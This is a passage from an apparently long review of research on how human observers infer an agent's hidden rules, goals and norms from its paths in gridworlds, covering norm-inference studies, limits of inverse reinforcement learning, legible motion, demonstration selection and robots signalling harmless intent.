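*Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference From Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) used the same two models and the same two ways of choosing examples. In each of 32 trials, participants steered a robot across a foreign planet to collect a sample, first on the familiar layout and then on the rearranged one. Each cell's appearance determined how much fuel the robot used there, but participants didn't know these amounts or which cells were the target.

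The researchers expected people to copy more when the costs were complicated, and to reason about costs when the demonstrations contained few situations similar to the new one. People's routes mostly looked like those of reward learners, and the few that looked like copying came mainly from maps with many kinds of cells. That fits the first expectation, but there were too few such routes to conclude much. Both people and the reward-learning program made fewer wasteful moves than the imitating program.

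The paper suggests that people rarely copied this time because copying gave them no advantage on the rearranged maps. The instructions may also have contributed. Lage and colleagues asked people to predict what an agent would do, while Ibs and colleagues asked them to find the lowest-cost route themselves, which comes close to telling them that costs explain the demonstrations. The demonstrations also ran all the way to a target, so participants could see where the robot had been going. The studies differ in too many ways to determine how much the instructions contributed.

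### Effects that are plausible but unmeasured

The teaching instruction is the only one listed at the start of this section that these experiments varied while keeping the paths the same. Varying it had a small effect on accuracy in one task and no detectable effect in the other. The remaining instructions are supported by good arguments but little data.

Naming the relevant features should help observers a great deal, because someone who has never thought of a rule about blue can't infer one. But studies usually name the features for everyone or for no one. Some people who were told the features still explained the grid agent's moves by its position, so naming them may not be enough. Without a comparison group that didn't get the instruction, we don't know how much it helped.

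Being told how competent the robot is should also change what an observer concludes, because a detour is stronger evidence of a rule when the robot is reliable than when it is careless, as the earlier example with two routes showed. The closest evidence comes from the children with the paperclips, some of whom saw the experimenter drop the block and say "Oops!" The experiment detected no difference in how much they explored compared with children who saw the experimenter place the block on purpose. This result may not apply to rules, because a magnet works the same way whether or not anyone meant to use it, whereas an accidental step onto orange is poor evidence that orange is allowed.

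The coloured-tile teachers gained from their partners' success, and the model relies on that shared interest. Observers who were told that a demonstrator might want to mislead them would have no reason to treat the robot's failure to cross blue as a message about blue.

The three-colour robot's six moves could help separate some of these effects if researchers ask about each colour. People who are told that the robot is teaching should become more certain that blue is forbidden, while their judgements of orange and purple should barely change. If they are told instead that its wheels slip, they should become less certain about orange and purple, because the detour around orange and the step onto purple could both be accidents. They should remain as uncertain about blue as before.

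## Which kinds of rules are easy or hard to see?

The three-colour robot has only prohibitions, each on a single colour. Other agents have more varied rules: a delivery robot may have to collect a key before it goes to a door, or dry its wheels after driving through a puddle. Each kind of rule affects the path differently, and an observer can mistake each for something else.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the observer sees | What else could explain it |
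|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never enter orange | A detour, or nothing if no useful route crosses orange | Dislike of orange, bad planning, a different goal |
| Obligation | Visit purple before the goal | A visit to purple, even when it makes the path longer | A liking for purple, or a route that happens to cross it |
| Soft preference | Crossing orange costs 2 | Short detours around orange, but crossings when the detour is long | A hard rule and some mistakes, or no rule |
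| Ordering rule | Key before door | The key always comes first | The key opens the door, or lies closer |
| Conditional rule | If wet, dry off before recharging | A visit to the drying tile, but only on trips through water | A liking for the drying tile, or a duty to visit it on every trip |
| Arbitrary rule | Move only on even-numbered turns | A regular pattern with no apparent purpose | A habit, or a quirk of the planner |

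These kinds of rules overlap. "Arbitrary" describes what a rule is about, so an arbitrary rule can also be a prohibition or an obligation. "Key before door" is an obligation that also specifies a sequence.

### Prohibitions, obligations and preferences

If all rules are hard, one completed path eliminates more possible obligations than prohibitions. The robot's six-move path visits seven of the 20 cells on its map. It didn't have to visit any of the other 13, since it finished without doing so, but it may still have a rule against entering some of them. Likewise, the path shows that the robot doesn't have to visit orange or blue, which leaves purple as the only colour it might have to visit. The observer can test this by moving the purple cell away from every useful route and seeing whether the robot still goes there.

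This works because the robot must meet the obligation before it reaches the goal. Nobody could catch a robot breaking a rule with no deadline, such as "visit purple at some point", because it might still visit purple later.

The best human evidence on obligations comes from studies of subgoals, places an agent visits on the way to somewhere else. In the third experiment by Baker and colleagues, people learned to expect a detour through an unmarked cell. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) had people infer the subgoals behind several action sequences that led to various destinations. But an agent may visit a subgoal because it wants to, so neither study shows that people saw the visits as compulsory.

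Observers need more than one map to determine a soft preference precisely, because they have to see both a detour the robot takes and one it rejects as too long. In the park experiment by Li and colleagues, people could often tell which terrain a robot preferred, but they did worse when the robot had to cross the other kind.

### Does it have to, or does it want to?

A robot that dislikes orange can take the same path as one with a rule against it. A single human action also rarely shows whether the person is following a norm or a preference. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, the 2019 study of social scenes, tested how people tell the two apart.

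Its 200 American participants read two illustrated stories. The first involves a possible obligation. Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return it. The second involves a possible prohibition. Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy may ask Avery to pick it up.

Some participants estimated how common the norms and desires were, and how people would act with or without them. The researchers built these estimates into several models. Other participants, about 50 for each story, judged what a character's behaviour showed about the norm and the characters' desires. The table gives the correlations between these judgements and the models' outputs.

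| What the model assumes | Returning the tray | Littering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms change what people want and also affect actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing what people want | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

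The model in the top row fitted best on average, but its lead is small and comes entirely from the littering story. For the tray, it fitted worse than the two models below it and no better than the one that left norms out. The participants' direct estimates support it more clearly. Participants believed that people can internalise a norm and still feel its pressure. They thought that a norm would change what a person wanted, and that, of two people with the same desire, the one under a norm would be more likely to comply.

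The study suggests that prohibitions separate the models better because they usually go against what people want. Someone who badly wants to drop the paper but holds on to it probably has a reason other than desire. But there was only one story of each kind, so the result could be due to some other difference between the tray and litter stories.

When Bailey left the tray, participants became less confident that the norm existed. They became more confident again if Casey then asked Bailey to return it. Casey's request is a kind of evidence that a lone agent's path can't provide.

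Watching several agents makes a shared rule easier to infer, even if they never correct each other, because they share norms but not necessarily desires. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the robots in a building have a rule against orange, and each robot independently has a 20% chance of disliking orange. A robot goes around orange if it has either motive and otherwise walks straight across. After one detour, the probability of a shared rule is 56%. If two other robots make the same detour, it rises to 97%. If the first robot instead makes the detour three times, the probability stays at 56%, because a robot that dislikes orange would go around it every time.

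### Learning norms by watching, in simulation

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) built a learner on this idea of shared norms. The study is a simulation with no human participants, in which agents gather apples on a grid beside a river that slowly becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, an agent must not take apples from someone else's territory, and a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them and updates its belief in each of 68 possible norms.

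Watching for longer helped the newcomer find more of the real norms but also led it to believe in more false ones. After 75 steps, it had found 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it believed in were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about two false norms for every real one. For instance, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so it had never seen anyone move in those conditions.

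The newcomer also missed a real obligation because the obligation was hard to fulfil. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but had to chase the cleaners around the map to do it. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4. A human observer might recognise that the farmer was trying to pay, much as people in the experiments by Alanqary and colleagues recognised which gem an agent wanted after it had wasted its key.

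In another version, agents died and newcomers replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations could disappear even when agents lived for 600. The obligations applied only to certain roles, so a newcomer sometimes had just one agent to learn from, compared with five for a prohibition. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. The result therefore doesn't show that obligations are harder to see in general.

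### Rules that depend on the past

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. Its rule is "key before door". It walks left to the key, turns around, and passes back through its starting cell on the way to the door. It left that cell going left the first time and right the second.

Fixed cell values can't reliably produce this path. A robot that only maximizes the value it collects from cells has the same best move from a given cell on every visit, unless two moves are equally good. The robot's history changes between the two visits, even though the cell doesn't. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for fixed cell values, so it can't recover a rule that depends on that history.

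*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested this with a simulated care robot that should help a person only if the person's last signal was a request for help. At each step, the person had a 10% chance of asking for help and a 10% chance of declining it. On the other steps, the robot had to remember the last signal. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and then controlled the robot. In each of 500 trials, it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, about as bad as flipping a coin.

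Fixed values are enough if the program's description of each situation includes the person's last signal. In the corridor, the program would need one set of values for a robot with the key and another for a robot without it. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows which part of the past matters practically knows the norm already. Recording everything isn't feasible either, since even on a 20-cell map there are over a million possible combinations of visited cells. A human observer faces the same difficulty, because she has to realise that the trip to the key matters before she can connect it with the door.

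Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a logical statement that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. These statements can include "until" and "eventually", so they can express the care robot's rule. But the search is slow, and the paper doesn't report that the program found this rule.

It did test norm inference on agents that had no norms. In 50 trials on a 4×4 grid, an agent pursued random rewards while the program tried to explain the agent's path with rules. In many trials, a program that followed the inferred rules earned nearly as much as the agent. This is useful for prediction, but it also means a rule can describe an agent's behaviour well even when the agent has no such rule.

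Fixed rewards also can't express some rules that limit combinations of choices. Suppose a robot may take a shortcut in either of two places but not in both, and taking neither is exactly as good as taking either one alone. Then neither shortcut changes the total reward, so taking both earns the same reward as the permitted options. The designer could put a small penalty on each shortcut, but the robot would then prefer to take none. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with this structure. It proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of paths.

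### Keys, doors and puddles

A robot that fetches a key before going to a door may be following a rule about keys, or it may just need the key to get in. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), a test for machines based on research with infants, includes a task that can help distinguish the two. An agent repeatedly uses a key to remove a barrier and then goes to an object. Later, the barrier is gone or no longer in the way. An agent that wanted only the object should now go straight to it, so fetching the key anyway suggests a rule or a habit. The same test would work with adults watching a gridworld. The key experiments by Alanqary and colleagues didn't include it, because their agents needed the keys to open doors.

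Soft ordering rules are harder to recognise because the order can change with the map. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot has to visit a school of fish and a shipwreck while avoiding coral reefs. It may visit them in either order but prefers to see the shipwreck first. A program learned this preference from 1,000 simulated paths, and its estimated probabilities were within 0.02 of the true ones. The researchers then moved the fish to a spot on the way to the shipwreck, and a robot following the learned rule visited the fish first. Someone who saw only this map could easily think the robot preferred the fish.

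Most trips may contain no evidence of a conditional rule. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) uses a robot that must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. When the robot stays dry, its path contains no sign of the drying rule.

A robot that plans ahead may hide the drying rule. If drying off takes four extra moves and going around the water takes two, it will always go around, and an observer will probably conclude that it has a rule against entering water. An accident is more informative. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), the robot slips into the water, visits the drying tile and then continues. An observer who already knows about the lava and the recharging tile can guess the drying rule from this one detour.

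Without such knowledge the rule is harder to find. *L*LM* (2024) gave an earlier generation of AI programs demonstrations of the same task and a verbal description that left out the drying rule. The programs could not consistently identify the full set of rules from either one alone. The closest human evidence on conditional rules comes from the café norms in *NormGym*, some of which depend on the colour of a customer's shirt.

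### Looser rules can be harder for people

The Game of Hidden Rules compares kinds of rules more directly than any of the path studies, but its players act instead of watching. They clear a 6×6 board by moving coloured shapes into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed, and the game immediately accepts or rejects each move. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) assigned about 25 people to each rule and recorded how long they took to begin a streak of ten correct moves. For the strict rules, the chance of guessing ten correct moves in a row is about one in a million.

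Under two of the four strict rules, the correct bucket depends on the piece, either on its shape or on which bucket is nearest to it. Under the other two, it depends on earlier moves, either alternating between two corners or going clockwise around all four. People found the four rules about equally hard. The only significant difference was that they did worse with alternating corners than with the nearest bucket. With so few people per rule, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

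Pulick and colleagues then loosened each rule so that more moves were correct.

| Strict rule | Looser version | Was the looser version harder for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Each shape has its own bucket | One shape can go anywhere | No clear sign (p = 0.50) |
| Each shape has its own bucket | Each shape has two buckets | No clear sign (p = 0.62) |
| Each piece goes into the nearest bucket | Pieces from two quarters of the board can go anywhere | No clear sign (p = 0.32) |
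| Alternate between bottom left and top right | Alternate between either bottom bucket and either top bucket | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Go clockwise | Every other move is free | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Go clockwise | Two moves in every four are free | Yes (p < 0.001) |

People found it harder to learn a sequence when the rule was more permissive, even though they had a better chance of getting ten moves right by luck. Pulick and colleagues suggest that free moves give people fewer errors to learn from. When the game accepts a move, the player can't tell whether the move followed the rule or the rule didn't apply. People who watch an agent that never breaks its rules see no rejected moves, so permissive rules may be even harder for them to learn, though nobody seems to have tested this.

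The learning algorithms in the 2023 study learned all the looser versions more easily, so results from machines are a poor guide to what people find hard. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) reports that newer AI systems learned nearest-bucket rules most easily and had considerably more difficulty with clockwise rules, whereas people showed no clear difference between the two. Researchers are still far from a general scale of difficulty. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using hidden rules to measure both human and artificial intelligence, but describes its ideas for mapping the rules' difficulty as very preliminary.

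### Arbitrary rules

Arbitrary rules are useful to researchers because nobody can guess them from general knowledge. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 such rules, including one that every contribution to a debate must be longer than 400 words. A model that starts to comply must have learned the rule from the community. For the same reason, observers may think an arbitrary rule is unlikely and need more evidence to accept it.

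The 50 café norms in *NormGym* are all arbitrary, but they differ in what an observer must track. The table shows how often two AI models completed a task on the familiar map without breaking the norm, and how often GPT-5.6 Sol did so when it knew the norm from the start.

| Kind of norm | What decides whether a move is allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
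| Access (12 norms) | The cell the agent enters | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | The direction of the move, the turn number or the agent's own earlier moves | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination (16) | Where others are standing in a queue | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation (11) | Who is using a seat or zone, the order of seating, or the agent's group | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All (50) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

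Both models did best on access norms, the only kind that a fixed value for each cell could express. Which other norms were difficult depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol followed queueing norms well when given them but rarely inferred them, whereas Claude Opus 5 did almost as well on queueing norms as on access norms.

The human results aren't enough to rank the kinds of norms by difficulty, because they cover only a few norms of each kind and the 88.0% for people reflects the best observed performance on each norm, not an average.

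One of the procedure norms requires customers to visit a marked zone before they sit down. To discover this rule, an observer has to connect a customer's choice of seat with something the customer did earlier. Unlike people, the AI models had a fixed limit on what they could keep. Their record held only the last ten steps and up to five earlier penalties, so the visit could easily drop out of it before the customer sat down.

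The stronger models improved their ideas about the norm during the first 50 of the 200 steps but made little progress after that. They also stated rules that didn't exist. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated at the end, 43% had no basis in the norm. In one café, it correctly described how the queue bent to the left but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. If researchers had asked it only about the queue, they would have missed these errors.

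### Can harmless extra rules help?

Many human communities have rules that serve no obvious practical purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to the community. Its example is the Awá people of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers found no practical reason for some of these customs. But when one man made very long arrows with bright feathers, others mocked him, which suggests the customs are rules and not just habits.

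Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules make it easier to see whether a community enforces its rules in general. In their model, everyone knows the rules but not how many of the others will punish a violation. Staying in the group is better than leaving only if at least half do. Important rules come up only now and then, but every silly rule gives members another chance to see who punishes violations. If nine out of ten rules are silly, members see ten interactions in the time it would otherwise take to see one.

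In simulations, groups of 100 agents had become unsure how many of their members were punishers. When 60% were punishers, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which helped the agents because they were better off leaving than staying. These benefits depend on silly rules being easy to maintain. If agents already knew how many punishers there were, extra rules were only a burden and made groups more likely to collapse.

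In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in a gridworld with learning programs of that time. The agents ate berries, one type of which made them ill 100 steps later. Without any taboo, they never learned to avoid the poisonous type. In other versions, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour, and others earned points by punishing it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave the agents more practice in punishing, and they became better at avoiding the poisonous one. But the group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training, partly because punishment reduced it.

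Both results come from models of agents, not experiments with people, and they concern whether a community enforces its rules. Working out what the rules are is a different problem, and extra rules can make it harder. If the three-colour robot also had harmless rules about three more colours, an observer would have more chances to notice that it follows rules at all, but would have to choose among 64 possible rule sets instead of eight.

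## Can an agent choose paths that make its rules easier to see?

The three-colour robot takes the shortest route its rules permit, so someone watching it learns nothing about blue. A robot that chose its path to show its rules might reveal more, as the human teachers did when they walked over safe colours they had no need to enter. To do this, a program needs a score for how much each possible path would reveal. Researchers first developed such a score for goals, and it needs some changes to work for rules.

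### A legibility score for goals

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), score a path by how strongly an observer would believe in the true goal while the robot is still on its way. For a robot that moves in steps, the score is

legibility = Σ [P(true goal | path up to move t) × f(t)] / Σ f(t)

P(true goal | path up to move t) is the probability the observer gives the true goal after move t. The weight f(t), which can be T − t for a path of T moves, makes early moves count more than late ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a path scores close to 1 if the observer is nearly sure of the right goal almost from the start.

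The probability comes from inverse planning:

P(goal | path so far) = [exp(−C − V(here)) / exp(−V(start))] × P(goal) / Z

C is the cost of the path so far. V(here) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the robot's current position to the goal, and V(start) is the lowest possible cost from its starting point. P(goal) and Z are defined as before. The fraction in square brackets compares reaching the goal via the path so far with going there directly from the start. It equals 1 if the robot has taken no wasted steps and shrinks with each one it takes.

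Suppose a robot has two possible goals, both four rows above it, one two columns to the right and the other two columns to the left. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The robot is heading for the right-hand goal, which takes six moves in any order. If it goes up first, the observer gives that goal a 50% probability for the first four moves, and the path's legibility score is 0.53. If it goes right first, the probability rises to 88% after one move and 98% after two, and the score is 0.95. The second path is far more legible, and both are the same length. Going one column past the goal before moving up would add two moves and leave the probability at 98%.

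Exaggeration can keep helping for longer when a robot moves freely instead of in steps. With two goals and the measure of path efficiency that Dragan and Srinivasa use, the legibility score keeps rising however far the path swings out to the side. They suspected that real viewers would get confused, so they limited how inefficient the path could become.

To find the right cap, they showed 297 people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one of seven paths, ranging from direct to extremely exaggerated, and stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. Moderate exaggeration helped significantly, and the best average came with a cap of 40. With a cap of 320, the average was not significantly lower, but people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated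 path were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The office robot's roundabout path in the experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues made people suspect the same thing.

### When the hidden thing is a rule

To apply the score to rules, a planner can replace the list of goals with a list of rule sets and calculate how probable the true set is after each move. This calculation has to include the cost of the path so far, which drops out for goals because it is the same wherever the robot is going. Under different rules, the same path can have different costs. A step onto orange costs nothing extra if orange is allowed, costs 2 more under the soft rule from the earlier example, and is impossible under a hard rule.

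Giving early moves more weight also makes less sense for rules than for goals, because a rule is still worth inferring after the robot has arrived and revealed its goal. The planner could therefore consider only what the observer believes after the last move. Early moves would still matter to a supervisor who has to decide midway whether to stop the robot.

Some rules are much harder to show than others. A robot can show that a colour is allowed by walking over it, which takes a few extra steps, but it can show that a colour is forbidden only by giving up a useful route across it. On the three-colour map, no useful route crosses blue. If the robot went up to row 4 and around all three colours, it would need ten moves, and an observer would conclude that purple was forbidden too. If it stepped onto purple first, then turned back and went over the top, it would need twelve moves, twice as many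 as necessary, and an observer who expected efficient travel would have no good explanation for the path.

Making the goal clear can even obscure a rule. In one example by Dragan and Srinivasa, the most legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than a viewer would expect, because this makes it easier to tell which of two goals the robot is heading for. Someone trying to work out how far the robot keeps from obstacles would probably misjudge the distance.

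### Legible moves in a maze

In a gridworld, the planner chooses one move at a time, and a move may fail. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, adapted legibility to such tasks with a method called PoL-MDP. The letters MDP stand for Markov decision problem, a description of a task in terms of its states, actions, chances and rewards. PoL-MDP replaces the task's usual reward with a reward for moves that point to the true goal:

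reward for a move = exp(β × Q(true goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(goal))

Q(goal) is the total reward the robot can expect if it makes this move now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The sum runs over all possible goals, and β sets how strongly differences in Q count. A move scores highest if it is good for the true goal and bad for the others. In one example, a shortest route to area B leads through area A, so a viewer would guess A at first. The method picks an equally short route that moves away from A early.

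Faria and colleagues tested this on 150 people, who each watched ten videos of a robot in a maze with six coloured areas. Participants stopped the video when they thought they knew which area the robot was heading for. One group saw legible paths and the other saw paths that were merely efficient.

| | Legible paths | Efficient paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct goal | 85% | 70% |
| Average time | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
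| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But the times partly repeat the result in the first row, because the researchers counted a wrong answer as if the participant had watched the whole video.

Rule sets could replace goals in this formula, but it scores each move independently of earlier ones. A robot would get the same score for its fifth step onto purple as for its first, even though the observer would already know from the first step that purple was allowed.

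### Choosing which trips people see

A path on one map may reveal a rule that a path on another map can't. A teacher can therefore choose which of the robot's trips to show, without changing how the robot behaves.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried this with a simulated car on a three-lane highway instead of a gridworld. The car's hidden rules were the weights its reward function gave to such things as distance from another car, acceleration and turning. The car always drove in the way that was best under that function. From 21,216 traffic situations, a program selected those in which the car's behaviour would make the true weights seem most probable to a viewer.

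The program's selection depends on its model of how viewers reason. An exact viewer would rule out any weights that would have led to even slightly different driving. One example was enough to teach such a viewer, because every other set of weights under consideration led to a slightly different path in that situation. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who reason less exactly. Some of these viewers rule out weights only when the resulting path would clearly differ from the one they saw, while others just consider those weights less likely. The models also differed in whether viewers compare paths by total reward, by distance on the road, or by general manoeuvre, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it.

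After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations. In each, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's style and rated their confidence. A confident answer raised their score if it was right and lowered it if it was wrong. The analysis covered 161 people. People did best with examples chosen for a viewer who rules out weights when the paths would look clearly different on the road. They did better than people who saw the single example chosen for an exact viewer (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model of the viewer as the best of five after seeing the results, which makes the comparison look stronger than it is. People who saw these examples also did not do significantly better than people who saw eight examples from randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

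How well people did depended on whether the examples covered the car's different manoeuvres, not on how many examples they saw. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, did worse on situations where it should merge behind than people who had seen neither. The first group seems to have concluded that the car always merged ahead. Huang and colleagues then added examples until every manoeuvre appeared at least once. People did better with this set than with random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. In a later version of the paper, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) concluded that their models still did not fully capture how people generalise from examples.

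The same mistake would lead someone who had seen only short detours around orange to think a soft rule was hard, unless another example showed the robot crossing orange.

### Examples that contradict what people expect

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into a method for gridworlds. Suppose a delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each move. The first demonstration shows it taking two extra moves to avoid mud, so a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. She doesn't know how much higher it is, and may well expect the robot to take four extra moves too. The robot would cross the mud instead, because it would lose 4 points by going around and only 3 by going through. A good second demonstration therefore shows the robot crossing mud when avoiding it would take four extra moves, and the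 viewer learns that the penalty is at most 4 points.

To find such demonstrations, the program samples reward weights that the viewer could still believe in. It works out which path she would expect under each of them and then chooses the demonstration that would rule out the most. The standard method compares the robot's path only with paths that differ by one initial move, and some of these make no sense under any weights, such as a path that first avoids the mud and then goes through it.

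Participants knew which features mattered but not how much weight each one had. The new demonstrations improved their predictions on hard maps but worsened them on easy ones. An ideal observer would have done equally well with either set of demonstrations, because both narrowed the possible weights by the same amount. The differences must therefore come from how people used the demonstrations.

The surprising demonstrations lowered scores on easy maps only for participants who were not introduced to the features gradually. When the surprising demonstrations introduced features gradually, for instance mud first and recharging stations later, participants got 91% of the easy maps right, about the same as people who saw the standard demonstrations. Without the gradual introduction, they got only 75% right. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from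 what people expected. Participants also said that the surprising demonstrations took more mental effort, and they watched them slightly more often.

### Showing how an agent has changed

*Assessing Policy Updates* tested four ways of showing people how a new version of an agent differs from the old one, so that they could judge whether it was better. The analysis covered 280 people, who knew how the agent scored points and had read that an update could make it worse. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves on one board, and the system replaced the agent with the available one that best matched their corrections.

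One group was only told that the agent had changed, and the update went ahead automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on a board picked because the two agents' scores differed most there, which the researchers call a salient contrast. A choice counted as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over 18 boards.

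People who saw salient contrasts chose correctly more often than any other group. The gain was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases they were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The researchers attribute the second group's acceptance of harmful updates to a bias towards assuming that feedback helps. Some of that acceptance may have been reasonable, because these people saw only the corrected board, and an agent can improve there while getting worse elsewhere. They were the best group at judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

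They were also the most likely to say that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. So people's sense of which demonstrations helped would have been a poor guide to choosing which ones to show.

The participants compared two agents and didn't have to identify a rule, but the method easily extends to identifying rules. The difference between a robot that is allowed to enter blue squares and one that isn't shows most clearly on a map with blue on the direct route. A supervisor with only one robot could simulate a robot under each rule she suspects and look for maps where the simulated paths differ.

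### Showing what a robot is not trying to do

Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, study how a robot could use its movements to reassure a viewer who suspects that it means harm. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot fears that it will steal valuables from a safe. Someone who already distrusts the robot would have little reason to believe its verbal assurances.

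They describe the owner's expectations as normative contracts. Each contract prohibits the agent from taking a certain action in a particular state. The owner's mistrust is the probability she assigns to the agent breaking a contract, averaged over all the ways she thinks it might behave. A signalling behaviour is one expected to lower this mistrust. An agent could do this by doing nothing, so the planner also has to make it do its job.

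Rani and colleagues propose two ways to signal. In both, the planner first calculates how useful each possible move would be to an imaginary agent whose only aim is to break contracts.

In preemptive commitment, the robot moves as quickly as it can to a position where it can no longer break any contract. For example, the cleaning robot might shut the door to the room with the safe if it has no way to reopen it. The planner gives the robot a very poor reward for every move until a contract-breaker in its place would have nothing left to gain, and its normal reward after that. This works only if the map allows an irreversible step, because a robot that can always get back to the safe can't commit itself.

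In legible avoidance, the robot prefers the moves that would be least useful to the contract-breaker, so the cleaning robot keeps away from the room with the safe. The designer sets a minimum for how well the robot must still do its task. Ordinary legibility instead puts reaching the goal first and clarity second. It also assumes that the viewer's list of possible goals includes the true one. Legible avoidance doesn't need such a list, so it is useful when the viewer has no idea what the robot is for.

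To test both strategies, Rani and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine guarding a valuable item. In the scenario, an unknown person had sent in a robot with unknown intentions, and participants were to stop it if they thought it might do damage. Each participant watched a cleaner, a delivery robot and a collector, each on a different grid. One robot took the optimal path for its task, one used preemptive commitment and one used legible avoidance. The researchers varied which robot took which kind of path. Participants then rated each robot from 1 to 7.

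| What participants rated | Optimal | Commitment | Avoidance | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was trying to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 | Avoidance lower than both |
| It was hiding its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 | Avoidance lower than both |
| Its behaviour was predictable | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 | Avoidance higher than both |
| It could be relied on to do its job | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 | Avoidance higher than commitment |
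| I could predict its next action | 5.07 | 4.80 | 5.70 | Avoidance higher than commitment; unclear for optimal |
| It made its goal clear | 5.20 | 5.03 | 5.67 | None between pairs |
| It followed the workspace rules | 5.67 | 5.20 | 5.90 | None between pairs |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 | None |

The paper contradicts itself about whether people could predict the next action better under avoidance than under optimal behaviour. The text describes the difference as significant, but the results table gives p = 1.000. This p-value may be a misprint, because a smaller difference on the similar question about predictability was significant.

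Two people (6.67%) stopped the robot that used avoidance, four (13.33%) stopped the one on the optimal path and eight (26.67%) stopped the one that used commitment. The paper reports no significance test for these numbers, and they are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. A plausible reason for the order is that the robot that used commitment had to move closer to the valuable item and, until it had finished committing, looked as if it was going to cause trouble. A perfect observer would have been completely reassured once the robot could no longer reach the item, but the people in the study may have decided before then.

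These ratings don't show whether people identified anything correctly. Nobody asked participants to name a robot's rule or predict its path on a new map. None of the three behaviours was meant to harm the item, so a participant who trusted every robot would have been right each time. To test whether avoidance helps people tell safe robots from dangerous ones, researchers would need to include some robots that try to harm the item.

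If the robot keeps away from the safe, that is good evidence that it isn't heading there but, as with the blue cell, it doesn't test whether the robot has a rule about the safe. To test that, the observer has to see the robot approach the safe and go around it, which a suspicious viewer might find less reassuring.

### What it costs to be clear

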